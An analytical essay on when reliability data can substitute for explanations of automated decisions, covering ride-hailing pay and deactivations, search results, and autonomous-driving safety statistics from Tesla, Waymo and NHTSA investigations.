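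A pricing algorithm can also apply a bad rule to every driver in a country, while a manager's bad rule affects only one team. People already demand reasons from one another when the stakes are high. American lenders, for example, had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Requiring a ride-hailing company to explain why it closed a driver's account holds software to the standard that many people would expect of a human boss.

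### How often people want an explanation

People manage to use everyday objects even though they understand them less well than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

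According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), one reason for such overconfidence may be that people believe they know whatever they can easily find with a search engine or an AI. As information becomes easier to get, they may overestimate their understanding even more.

People may also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks, "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a wireless speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves carry the sound. Many questions about how apps work are probably also about how to use them.

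Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied systems in daily use whose mistakes have minor consequences. The 21 people they interviewed tended to think that reading an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. In a second study, 14 people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7 percent of their entries.

This is good evidence that an app shouldn't explain every suggestion. It doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary, because a small share of decisions can include the ones that matter most. Bunt and colleagues also studied users, not people such as the baking-site owner, who bears the consequences of a ranking she did not ask for. Rozenblit and Keil's result is also a reason for caution, because people who overestimate their understanding won't ask for an explanation even when they need one.

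Whether people value explanation over accuracy also depends on the setting. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. Participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other areas. The argument from reliability may therefore persuade fewer people outside health care.

### Five conditions, tested on three outputs

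The medical examples are persuasive partly because they have features that other decisions lack. People agree that a patient should recover, and a trial can count how many do. For reliability to take the place of explanation, five conditions need to hold:

- People agree on what a right result is.
- They soon find out whether a result was right.
- The operator has tested the system in the conditions in which people use it.
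- Outsiders can check the results.
- People can bear the cost of the errors that remain.

The table applies these conditions to an arrival time in a ride-hailing app, a search result and a pay offer.

| Condition | Arrival time | Search result | Pay offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes, the moment the car arrives | For some queries | No |
| Prompt feedback | Within minutes | Only on the pages people open | Drivers learn what they earned, not what they should have earned |
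| Tests in the conditions of use | Every trip is a test | Good for common queries, weaker for rare ones | Possible for predictions such as trip length, not for fairness |
| Outside checks | Easy | Partial | Very hard without company records |
| Bearable errors | Usually | Usually for searchers, less often for site owners | Small on one trip, but they add up |

A passenger can measure how well a ride-hailing app predicts arrival times without knowing anything about neural networks. Suppose it predicts waits of 4, 6, 5, 8 and 3 minutes, and the cars take 5, 6, 7, 9 and 3. The predictions are off by 0.8 minutes on average and by 2 at most, so she can allow two extra minutes if she has a train to catch. An explanation of the network's 141 million parameters would not help her plan any better.

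She can't check the estimate behind her fare in this way, because she never sees it.

Someone who searches Google for a museum's opening hours can check the answer by visiting, but someone who searches for a bread recipe can judge only the pages they open. Suppose 40 pages would suit the searcher, and eight of the ten results on the first screen are among them. The searcher sees a success rate of 80 percent, although Google has shown only 20 percent of the suitable pages. He is satisfied because he needs only one recipe. But his satisfaction doesn't explain why Google left out the other 32 pages, which matters to the people who own them.

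Omissions from search results matter more when people are researching a medical treatment or a candidate for office. They may come away with a one-sided view and never find out. Google tests its results with human raters, but it also writes the guidelines the raters follow. Outsiders can check for some kinds of unfairness from the results page, as the European Commission did with Google's treatment of its own services, but only when they know what to compare.

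When a ride-hailing company offers a driver $11.40 for a twenty-minute trip, there is no correct price to compare the offer with. The company could call its system reliable because it predicts trip lengths well, because drivers accept most offers or because revenue rises, but none of these shows that the pay is fair.

Greater accuracy could even make matters worse for drivers. A company could train a model to find the lowest payment each driver would accept. If a driver would take $11.40 but refuse $11.30, an offer of $11.40 would be almost perfectly accurate, yet this is the practice drivers complain about. Uber denies that it personalises pay in this way. To judge that denial, a driver needs to know which data go into her offers, and accuracy figures don't include that information.

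Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions of this kind. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used software to decide who got one, they would want an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it was less accurate, because they think a fair procedure is worth the lost accuracy. Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues likewise argue in *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) that fairness demands explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. Less is at stake in a pay offer than in dialysis, but a pay offer also divides a resource, the passenger's money, between people with competing interests.

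Defenders of the reliability argument could answer that outsiders can also test fairness from results. Fare records would show drivers the company's share, and a comparison of simultaneous offers could reveal personalised pay. Drivers might learn more from this evidence than from a list of pricing factors. But they would still have to argue about which differences in pay are acceptable, and for that they need to know the reasons for them. It may be fair to pay one driver more because she is farther from the passenger, but unfair to do so because the other driver has rarely refused a low offer.

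### What people do with an accurate result

Hatherley and colleagues challenge the argument even within medicine. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors sometimes reject good advice from software, especially when the software seems opaque or they have seen it make a mistake. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good than a more accurate but opaque one.

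Suppose doctors working alone are right 85 percent of the time. An opaque system is right 95 percent of the time, but they follow it in only half of cases. An interpretable system is right 92 percent of the time, and they follow it in nine cases out of ten. If they don't choose the cases with any skill, the results are:

opaque: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85 = 90 percent

interpretable: 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 85 = 91.3 percent

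In this example the less accurate system does better, but with different figures it would do worse, so only a trial with real doctors can settle which system is better. London, like Babic and colleagues, calls for trials in realistic use, so the two sides agree more than their language suggests. They disagree mainly about what to assume before anyone has run a trial.

The evidence on whether explanations improve people's decisions is mixed. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to over-rely on automation, though the effect depended on the type of explanation and the field. They also cite a study in which explanations did not improve clinicians' decisions, and research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Drivers who supervise driver-assistance systems face a similar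 task with much less time.

Lim and colleagues think explanations also help professionals learn. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and the software recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. With an opaque system, she would have to either overrule a model that is usually right or act against her own judgment without knowing where she went wrong.

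People don't always learn anything from an explanation. Lim and colleagues discuss a case in which software recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient likes badminton. The explanation might be faithful, but neither doctor nor patient could do much with it. Lim and colleagues conclude that designers should show how relevant factors affected a recommendation, and treat transparency as one benefit to weigh against others, including accuracy.

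Another proposal is to have a language model write a justification for each recommendation, whether or not it matches how the recommending system decided. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled speaker to defend all her decisions. Since the speaker could also defend a bad decision convincingly, a convincing defense would give patients little reason to trust the doctor.

Explanations may matter more for future decisions than for the present one. *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about today's patient, and that the best reason to seek an explanation is to improve later care. Operators can also use explanations to improve a system's later decisions. Uber's engineers could repair the software after the Tempe crash because they knew that it had discarded Herzberg's earlier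 positions.

### Contesting a decision

A reliable system still makes mistakes, and the people harmed by them need a way to show that the system got their case wrong. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to understand the rules institutions use to judge them, so that they can plan ahead to get a better result and challenge a decision that has gone wrong.

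Suppose a ride-hailing company closes 1,000 accounts for fraud, and its software is right about 990 of them. The company can truthfully tell every driver that the software is 99 percent reliable. The other ten drivers are honest and have lost their income, but they can't use that figure to prove their honesty, because the 990 dishonest drivers could quote it too. An honest driver needs to know why the software flagged her account. If the company tells her that the routes of 14 trips did not match the fares, she may be able to show that the police had closed a road.

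Defenders of opaque systems answer that this is a reason to involve people rather than to make the model transparent. The 2025 review concludes that fairness and fundamental rights rule out opaque medical systems that decide alone. It finds no such objection when a person makes the decision and treats the software's output as one piece of evidence, because that person can give reasons and hear an appeal.

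This is a good answer only if the reviewer examines the case independently. If her role is little more than symbolic, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found it was at Uber, the only reason she can give is that the software is usually right. The reviewer needs the records of the 14 trips and the authority to restore the account, but she doesn't have to know how the fraud model combined its inputs. The driver needs to see enough of the trip records to reply.

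## Why reliability is hard to prove when failures are rare and severe

In the fraud example, the company could check 1,000 closed accounts to work out how often its software was right. Companies that make driving software have far less data on the failures that matter most. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every death on the road. A car with three times that death rate would still have a 72 percent chance of driving ten million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the car is safe.

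### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same tiny chance, F, of a fatal failure in every mile. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − F, and through n miles with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below F, testers need a run so long that a car failing at that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

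n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. After n miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

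| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than humans, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 percent better than humans | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

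The distances in the third row are so long because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events observed. A count of x events is uncertain by about 1.96 × √x, so estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. The distances in the bottom row give testers an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of 20 percent. If the cars were only 5 percent better than human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles.

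The fatality rate for human drivers also changes. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.10 in 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for that period, using a separate data series. At the 2025 rate, the basic requirement is 272 million miles, almost the same as in 2016.

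Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Using its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, the required distance would rise from 275 million to 300 million miles. More seriously, the formula treats every mile as independent of the others, but all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a single fault could cause several crashes in a week.

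Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. Fleets have since become far larger. Tesla's customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate, about three people would die over that distance. Even with no deaths, a significant result would require 272 million miles, slightly more than the taxis had driven.

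However, both companies' cars have driven far enough to measure how often less severe crashes happen. The dispute is now mainly about which crashes to count and what to compare them with.

### What an average hides

Suppose 1 percent of a car's miles are in glare from a low sun, and the car crashes ten times as often there as elsewhere. If it has one crash per million miles in normal light, its overall rate is:

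0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

This dangerous weakness raises the overall rate by only 9 percent. By Kalra and Paddock's method, testers would need to record roughly 900 crashes to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

If engineers sorted the crashes by lighting, they would find the problem much sooner. Over 100 million miles, the car would have 99 crashes in normal light and ten in glare, where the normal rate would produce one. But somebody has to think of sorting by glare, and the company has to record how many miles its cars drive in it. Engineers might get the idea from a single crash. If they trace it to a camera blinded by the sun, they know to examine other miles driven in glare.

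The average can also be wrong for a particular person. A woman who drives west every evening might spend 20 percent of her miles in glare. Her crash rate would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per million miles, more than two and a half times the published figure. The size of the effect is invented, but the weakness is realistic. NHTSA is investigating FSD crashes in glare and other poor visibility.

### Why old evidence loses value

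The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labelled video to train FSD. Some said each update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. Screens in their office showed how far cars drove between driver interventions, and one worker said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market".

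A company can pool the results from all its software versions, as Waymo mostly does, but then some of the evidence is about software that no longer drives the cars. If it counts only the latest version, it may have too few miles. Suppose a company's current software has driven 50 million miles with no deaths. The rule of three would give an upper limit of six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

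Safety results from existing cities are also weaker evidence for a new city. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets Waymo uses, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. None of the five areas in Waymo's published results gets much snow, but in July 2026 Waymo said it was preparing to drive without a human in four more cities, including Denver, where it snows every winter. It was also beginning to test its software in a new model of car.

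After a system changes, engineers need to know what causes its failures and whether the change affects those causes to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. In Tempe, an Uber car hit a woman pushing a bicycle at night. The records showed that the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her. Keeping those positions would fix the fault, which could otherwise recur in daylight, in any city, with anyone the software had trouble classifying, such as a person pushing a loaded shopping trolley. Someone who knew only the circumstances of the crash might have concluded that the car was dangerous in the dark, but better headlights would not fix the fault.

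### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. The figure came from comparing the distance between crashes for Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot system with the distance for the average American driver.

Reuters found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar device deployed, but compared them with all American crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using the airbag-crash category in the federal data Tesla had used, the ratio fell from ten to about three.

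In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from its figures because drivers use it mainly on highways, where crashes are less frequent. It kept the mismatched crash categories and later claimed on its website that FSD was seven times safer than the average driver.

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Most new cars have features such as automatic emergency braking that prevent crashes while a person is driving. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), a critique of Tesla's November figures, therefore compares Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) with manually driven Teslas that have these features. Cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 1.8 times the 5 million miles for the others. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doesn't trust even this figure, partly because people may use FSD mostly on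 easy roads.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on at some point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla says its limit allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can need much longer. Suppose a car using FSD drifts towards a lorry, and the driver switches the software off, loses control and crashes eight seconds later. Tesla would have to report the crash to NHTSA but could leave it out of its own FSD statistics.

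Tesla also relies on cars to report their crashes automatically, and a car can't do this if the crash destroys its transmitter. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received any data. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited this problem in a letter to NHTSA, along with the crash categories, the age of the cars and the five-second limit (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Reports are probably also missing for Teslas that people drive themselves, so the missing reports should distort comparisons with other makes more than comparisons between Teslas.

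### Tesla's case

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but its dashboard addresses some of the criticisms. Tesla published the dashboard in September 2026 to support its application for EU-wide approval, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). It compares nearly two billion miles of FSD driving in North America in 2025 with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features. In this comparison, FSD had 69 percent fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50 percent fewer on busier urban streets and 40 percent fewer on local streets.

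Comparing each type of road separately is important because 63 percent of FSD miles were on highways, while 46 percent of the miles people drove themselves were. According to the baseline in Tesla's earlier report, the average American driver has a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, the difference in roads would make FSD appear about 17 percent safer even if the software had no effect.

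The dashboard is much better evidence than the claim that FSD is ten times safer, and it shows a much smaller advantage, between about 1.7 and 3.2 times. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for weather, darkness, traffic or the difficulty of the driving, and that the results don't prove FSD caused the difference. If people switch FSD off when rain starts or traffic gets complicated, the hardest miles count as human driving. A person also supervises FSD throughout, so the figures measure how safely the software and the person drive together.

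Tesla also reports that cars using FSD triggered automatic emergency braking 74 to 84 percent less often than cars that people drove. This could mean the cars using FSD had fewer near misses. But the measure can miss the most dangerous failures. If neither FSD nor the emergency braking detects an object, the car won't brake and no near miss will appear in the data.

Tesla's engineers drove FSD for more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company blamed on the software. By the rule of three, this shows only that such collisions happen less than about once every 264,000 miles. The average American driver goes farther than that between major collisions, even away from highways, so the test can't show that FSD is safer. Alvarez reports Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes over a larger sample, 63 million miles driven by customers in five European countries.

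The former workers' accounts include specific failures that these rates can't show. They described FSD failing to stop for school buses, make way for emergency vehicles or brake on motorway exits. Reuters did not see the videos, and the workers saw only the clips their managers assigned, so they can't say how often these failures happen. But a regulator who knows about the school buses can test for that failure directly, without waiting until enough children are hurt to affect the average.

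### Crash reports the public can't read

Outsiders could settle more of this dispute if they had complete crash reports and mileage. Under an NHTSA order, companies must report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. The order doesn't require them to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies.

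Tesla also has crash details removed from the public version as confidential business information. Koopman says no other company withholds as much. The senators asked NHTSA why it allows this, since its chief counsel can review confidentiality requests. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal records listed three more fatal crashes with one of the two systems in use, and that redactions limited what the public could learn about them.

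This secrecy can hurt Tesla as well as its critics. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Average human drivers would have had about four crashes over that distance by one estimate and 1.6 by another, so the robotaxis' crash rate was either three and a half times or almost nine times the human rate. Both comparisons may be unfair to Tesla, because companies must report even minor damage from their driverless cars, while NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 60 percent of damage-only crashes to the police. If the public could read what happened in each of the 14 crashes, it could tell scraped bumpers from serious failures.

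Some secrecy may be legitimate, for example to protect a crash victim's privacy or details of the software's design. But it is less clear why Tesla needs to hide whether the sun was shining into the camera or whether the car hit a parked vehicle, since its competitors publish such details.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo provides the best evidence that a company can show its system is safe without explaining each decision. It compares crashes involving its driverless cars with those involving human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, regardless of who was at fault.

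| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, even though three is a small number. If Waymo had been lucky and its true average for that distance were nine crashes, its rate would still be about 84 percent lower than the human one.

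Waymo bases the human rates on police records from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, since it has driven few miles on them, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or one per 100. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first figure would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

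Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people don't report to the police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes its mileage, a list of the crashes and the human baselines, so other researchers can repeat the calculations. Scientific journals have also reviewed its methods. Tesla publishes detailed totals in its dashboard, but not a list of crashes that outsiders could check.

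Critics say the comparison still isn't close enough. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi is more or less likely to crash than a human driver on an equivalent trip, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. Waymo's baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars, and does not account for time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

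Older cars don't seem to explain much of the difference between Waymo's safety record and that of human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. Waymo says there is no suitable public data on sober or professional drivers. To match Waymo's record, these drivers would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver. The critics are right that the results can't simply be extended to freeways or snow, but Waymo's advantage on the streets it has driven is too large to dismiss.

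### What explanations add to good crash data

An explanation of how the car chooses its path would add very little to these results for a passenger deciding whether to take a Waymo across Phoenix. The reliability argument works well here, even though the software includes large neural networks that nobody can fully interpret.

Crash rates are less useful for deciding whether to release a new version of the software, because that version has no crash record yet. Waymo says it doesn't use its crash comparisons to decide whether a new version is safe enough. It relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the possible hazards, the standard the system must meet for each, and the test results. Engineers can list the hazards properly only if they understand how earlier versions failed.

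Explanations can also show why a good overall rate contains a weaker result. Waymo's cars were in 12 airbag crashes at junctions, where human drivers would have had 241. The improvement was much smaller in rear-end crashes, 34 compared with 57. The totals don't show how many of those 34 happened because another driver was following too closely and how many because the Waymo braked for no good reason, like the car under the bridge. To find out, the company would have to examine why its car braked in each case.

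Crash rates leave out some harms, such as a car blocking an ambulance without hitting it. The senators' letter cites a report that five Waymos blocked emergency crews during a shooting. Counting such incidents would show how common they are, and explaining why they happened would help engineers prevent more of them.

Investigating failures also takes much less work than explaining every decision. Waymo's 271.3 million miles included only about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed. Engineers can investigate that many crashes individually, and a regulator can check their conclusions, but statistics from so few crashes cannot reveal every weakness.

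## What a supervising driver needs to know

A passenger in a driverless taxi never has to take over, so she mostly needs to know that it has a good crash record. A driver-assistance system's record depends partly on the driver. If the car doesn't brake for a stopped lorry, he has to notice and brake himself. He will be readier to do that if he has some idea of when the car might fail, which he can't learn from knowing that it handles 99.99 percent of situations correctly.

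### How a better system can get worse supervision

The number of failures that nobody corrects depends on both the software and the driver:

uncorrected failures = failures that need a human × share the human misses

Suppose an early version of a system needs its driver to step in 100 times in 100,000 miles, and she misses 1 percent of those occasions, leaving one failure uncorrected. A later version needs her only ten times over the same distance, but she has come to rely on it and misses 20 percent, leaving two failures uncorrected. The car is now twice as dangerous, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. It would have become safer if she had missed fewer than 10 percent. These figures are invented, and fleet crash rates can't provide real ones because they measure the software and the driver together.

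Drivers also have little chance to learn from rare failures. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with a system that needs help every 10,000 miles will see about one failure a year, and has a 30 percent chance of seeing none in a given year. If one failure in ten happens in low sun, she will wait more than eight years on average to see one of those.

Research on attention suggests that drivers may miss more as automation increases. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a series of studies from 2014 in which drivers looked less at the centre of the road during automated driving and grew more tired as the level of automation rose. They were also worse at taking back control if they had been doing something else. A 2018 study found that drivers overestimated how reliable such systems were. These studies compared different levels of automation, so they don't show how much attention falls when one company's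 system improves.

Level 2 systems require drivers to stay attentive, but the systems' design makes this harder, which *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes as a paradox. Partial automation can also weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, even though they remain legally accountable.

### The seconds around a takeover

At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 60 metres before she starts to brake. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres (30² ÷ (2 × 7)). If she looks up and sees a stationary car 100 metres ahead, she will hit it at about 18 metres per second (41 mph). If she responds in one second, she will stop with nearly 6 metres to spare.

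Many drivers need more than two seconds to take back control of the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so when nothing was urgent. People hurry in an emergency, so the longest times don't predict how long drivers would take before a crash. But a system that gives everyone the average time will give slower drivers too little.

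Most takeover experiments use simulators and measure time from when the car asks the driver to take over. Level 2 systems often make no request, because the driver is supposed to notice the problem. Wang and Zhou therefore studied recordings from ordinary roads, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded unclear cases and takeovers where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, which left 6,206. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off.

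In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds.

In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch on average. This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, since a car needs time to slow down. But a warning that leaves just enough time to take over may not leave enough time to avoid a crash.

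Wang and Zhou also studied what might prompt people to step in. They fitted a formula to how drivers braked after taking over, and used it to estimate how a person would have driven just before. They compared approaches that led to a takeover with approaches from the same drives where the assistance stayed on. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing the gap faster than the formula predicted for a gap of that size. Drivers may therefore step in when the car brakes later than they would. They can notice this without an explanation, but only if they are watching the road, and by then the gap is already shrinking.

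Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, and who are probably keener on the technology than most drivers. The 16,446 takeover clips all centre on moments when the assistance switched off, so they alone can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't.

A fast takeover isn't always a good one, because a driver can grab the wheel before she understands what is happening. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore measured takeover quality separately from reaction time, in nine simulated scenarios that combined three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks.

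### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million.

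NHTSA first described the problem as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. In the upgraded case, the agency describes the problem as a failure to detect that the system's view is impaired and to warn the driver.

When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. At 30 metres per second, a warning half a second before impact leaves the driver only 15 metres in which to react. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

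Tesla began developing an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier warning might still have come too late. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It was also examining six more recent incidents.

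NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, raises the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that FSD's view was impaired or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. NHTSA asked how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

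A company can have a good reason to tone down an alert. Suppose poor visibility seriously impairs the cameras on one trip in 200, and the software detects 90 percent of these cases but also gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the other trips. On average, 200 trips would produce 0.9 correct warnings and about ten false ones, so only about one warning in twelve would be correct. Drivers would soon learn to ignore a loud red alert that was usually wrong. But a quiet yellow alert is easier to miss when it is correct, and more accurate detection is the better remedy. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its error counts, which would show how much the company faced this trade-off.

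Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, but NHTSA notes that this appears in a footnote, in smaller print, below the words "Drives for You". In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using it, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA has not ruled on whether these statements misled anyone, but a driver who believed them would have had less reason to watch the road in glare.

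According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of vision that glare causes. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

The public may never see Tesla's answers to NHTSA. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently, because competitors could use them to improve their own cars and "nefarious actors" could use them to damage the brand. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Even if Tesla keeps its software design secret, drivers need to know how badly fog or glare reduces what the cameras can detect.

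Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including the one on driver alerts. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the case. Electrek reports that the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. On that schedule, this analysis would finish by September 2027.

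### What the car is doing, why, and whether it can see

A car can give its driver three kinds of information while it is driving.

| Information | Example | Can the driver find out without being told? | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car is doing | "Car is braking" | Yes, by feeling it | Just before the car acts |
| Why it is doing it | "Obstacle ahead" | Often, by watching the road | Just before the car acts |
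| Whether it can see well enough | "Sun is blinding the cameras" | No | When visibility drops, before any obstacle appears |

Explaining each manoeuvre would have helped drivers little in crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, because the car didn't brake for it and there was no braking to explain. A warning that the cameras' view was impaired could have helped. Drivers can't judge this from their own view, because they may see well through sunglasses while glare blinds a camera. They can't tell from the car's screen either, since it can show an empty road both when the road is clear and when the cameras have missed something.

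Suppose glare means that a car can detect a stationary vehicle only 60 metres away. At 30 metres per second, it needs 64 metres to stop even if it brakes at once. If the driver needs two seconds to respond, the car must slow to about 18 metres per second for him to stop within 60 metres:

2 × 18 + 18² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 59 metres

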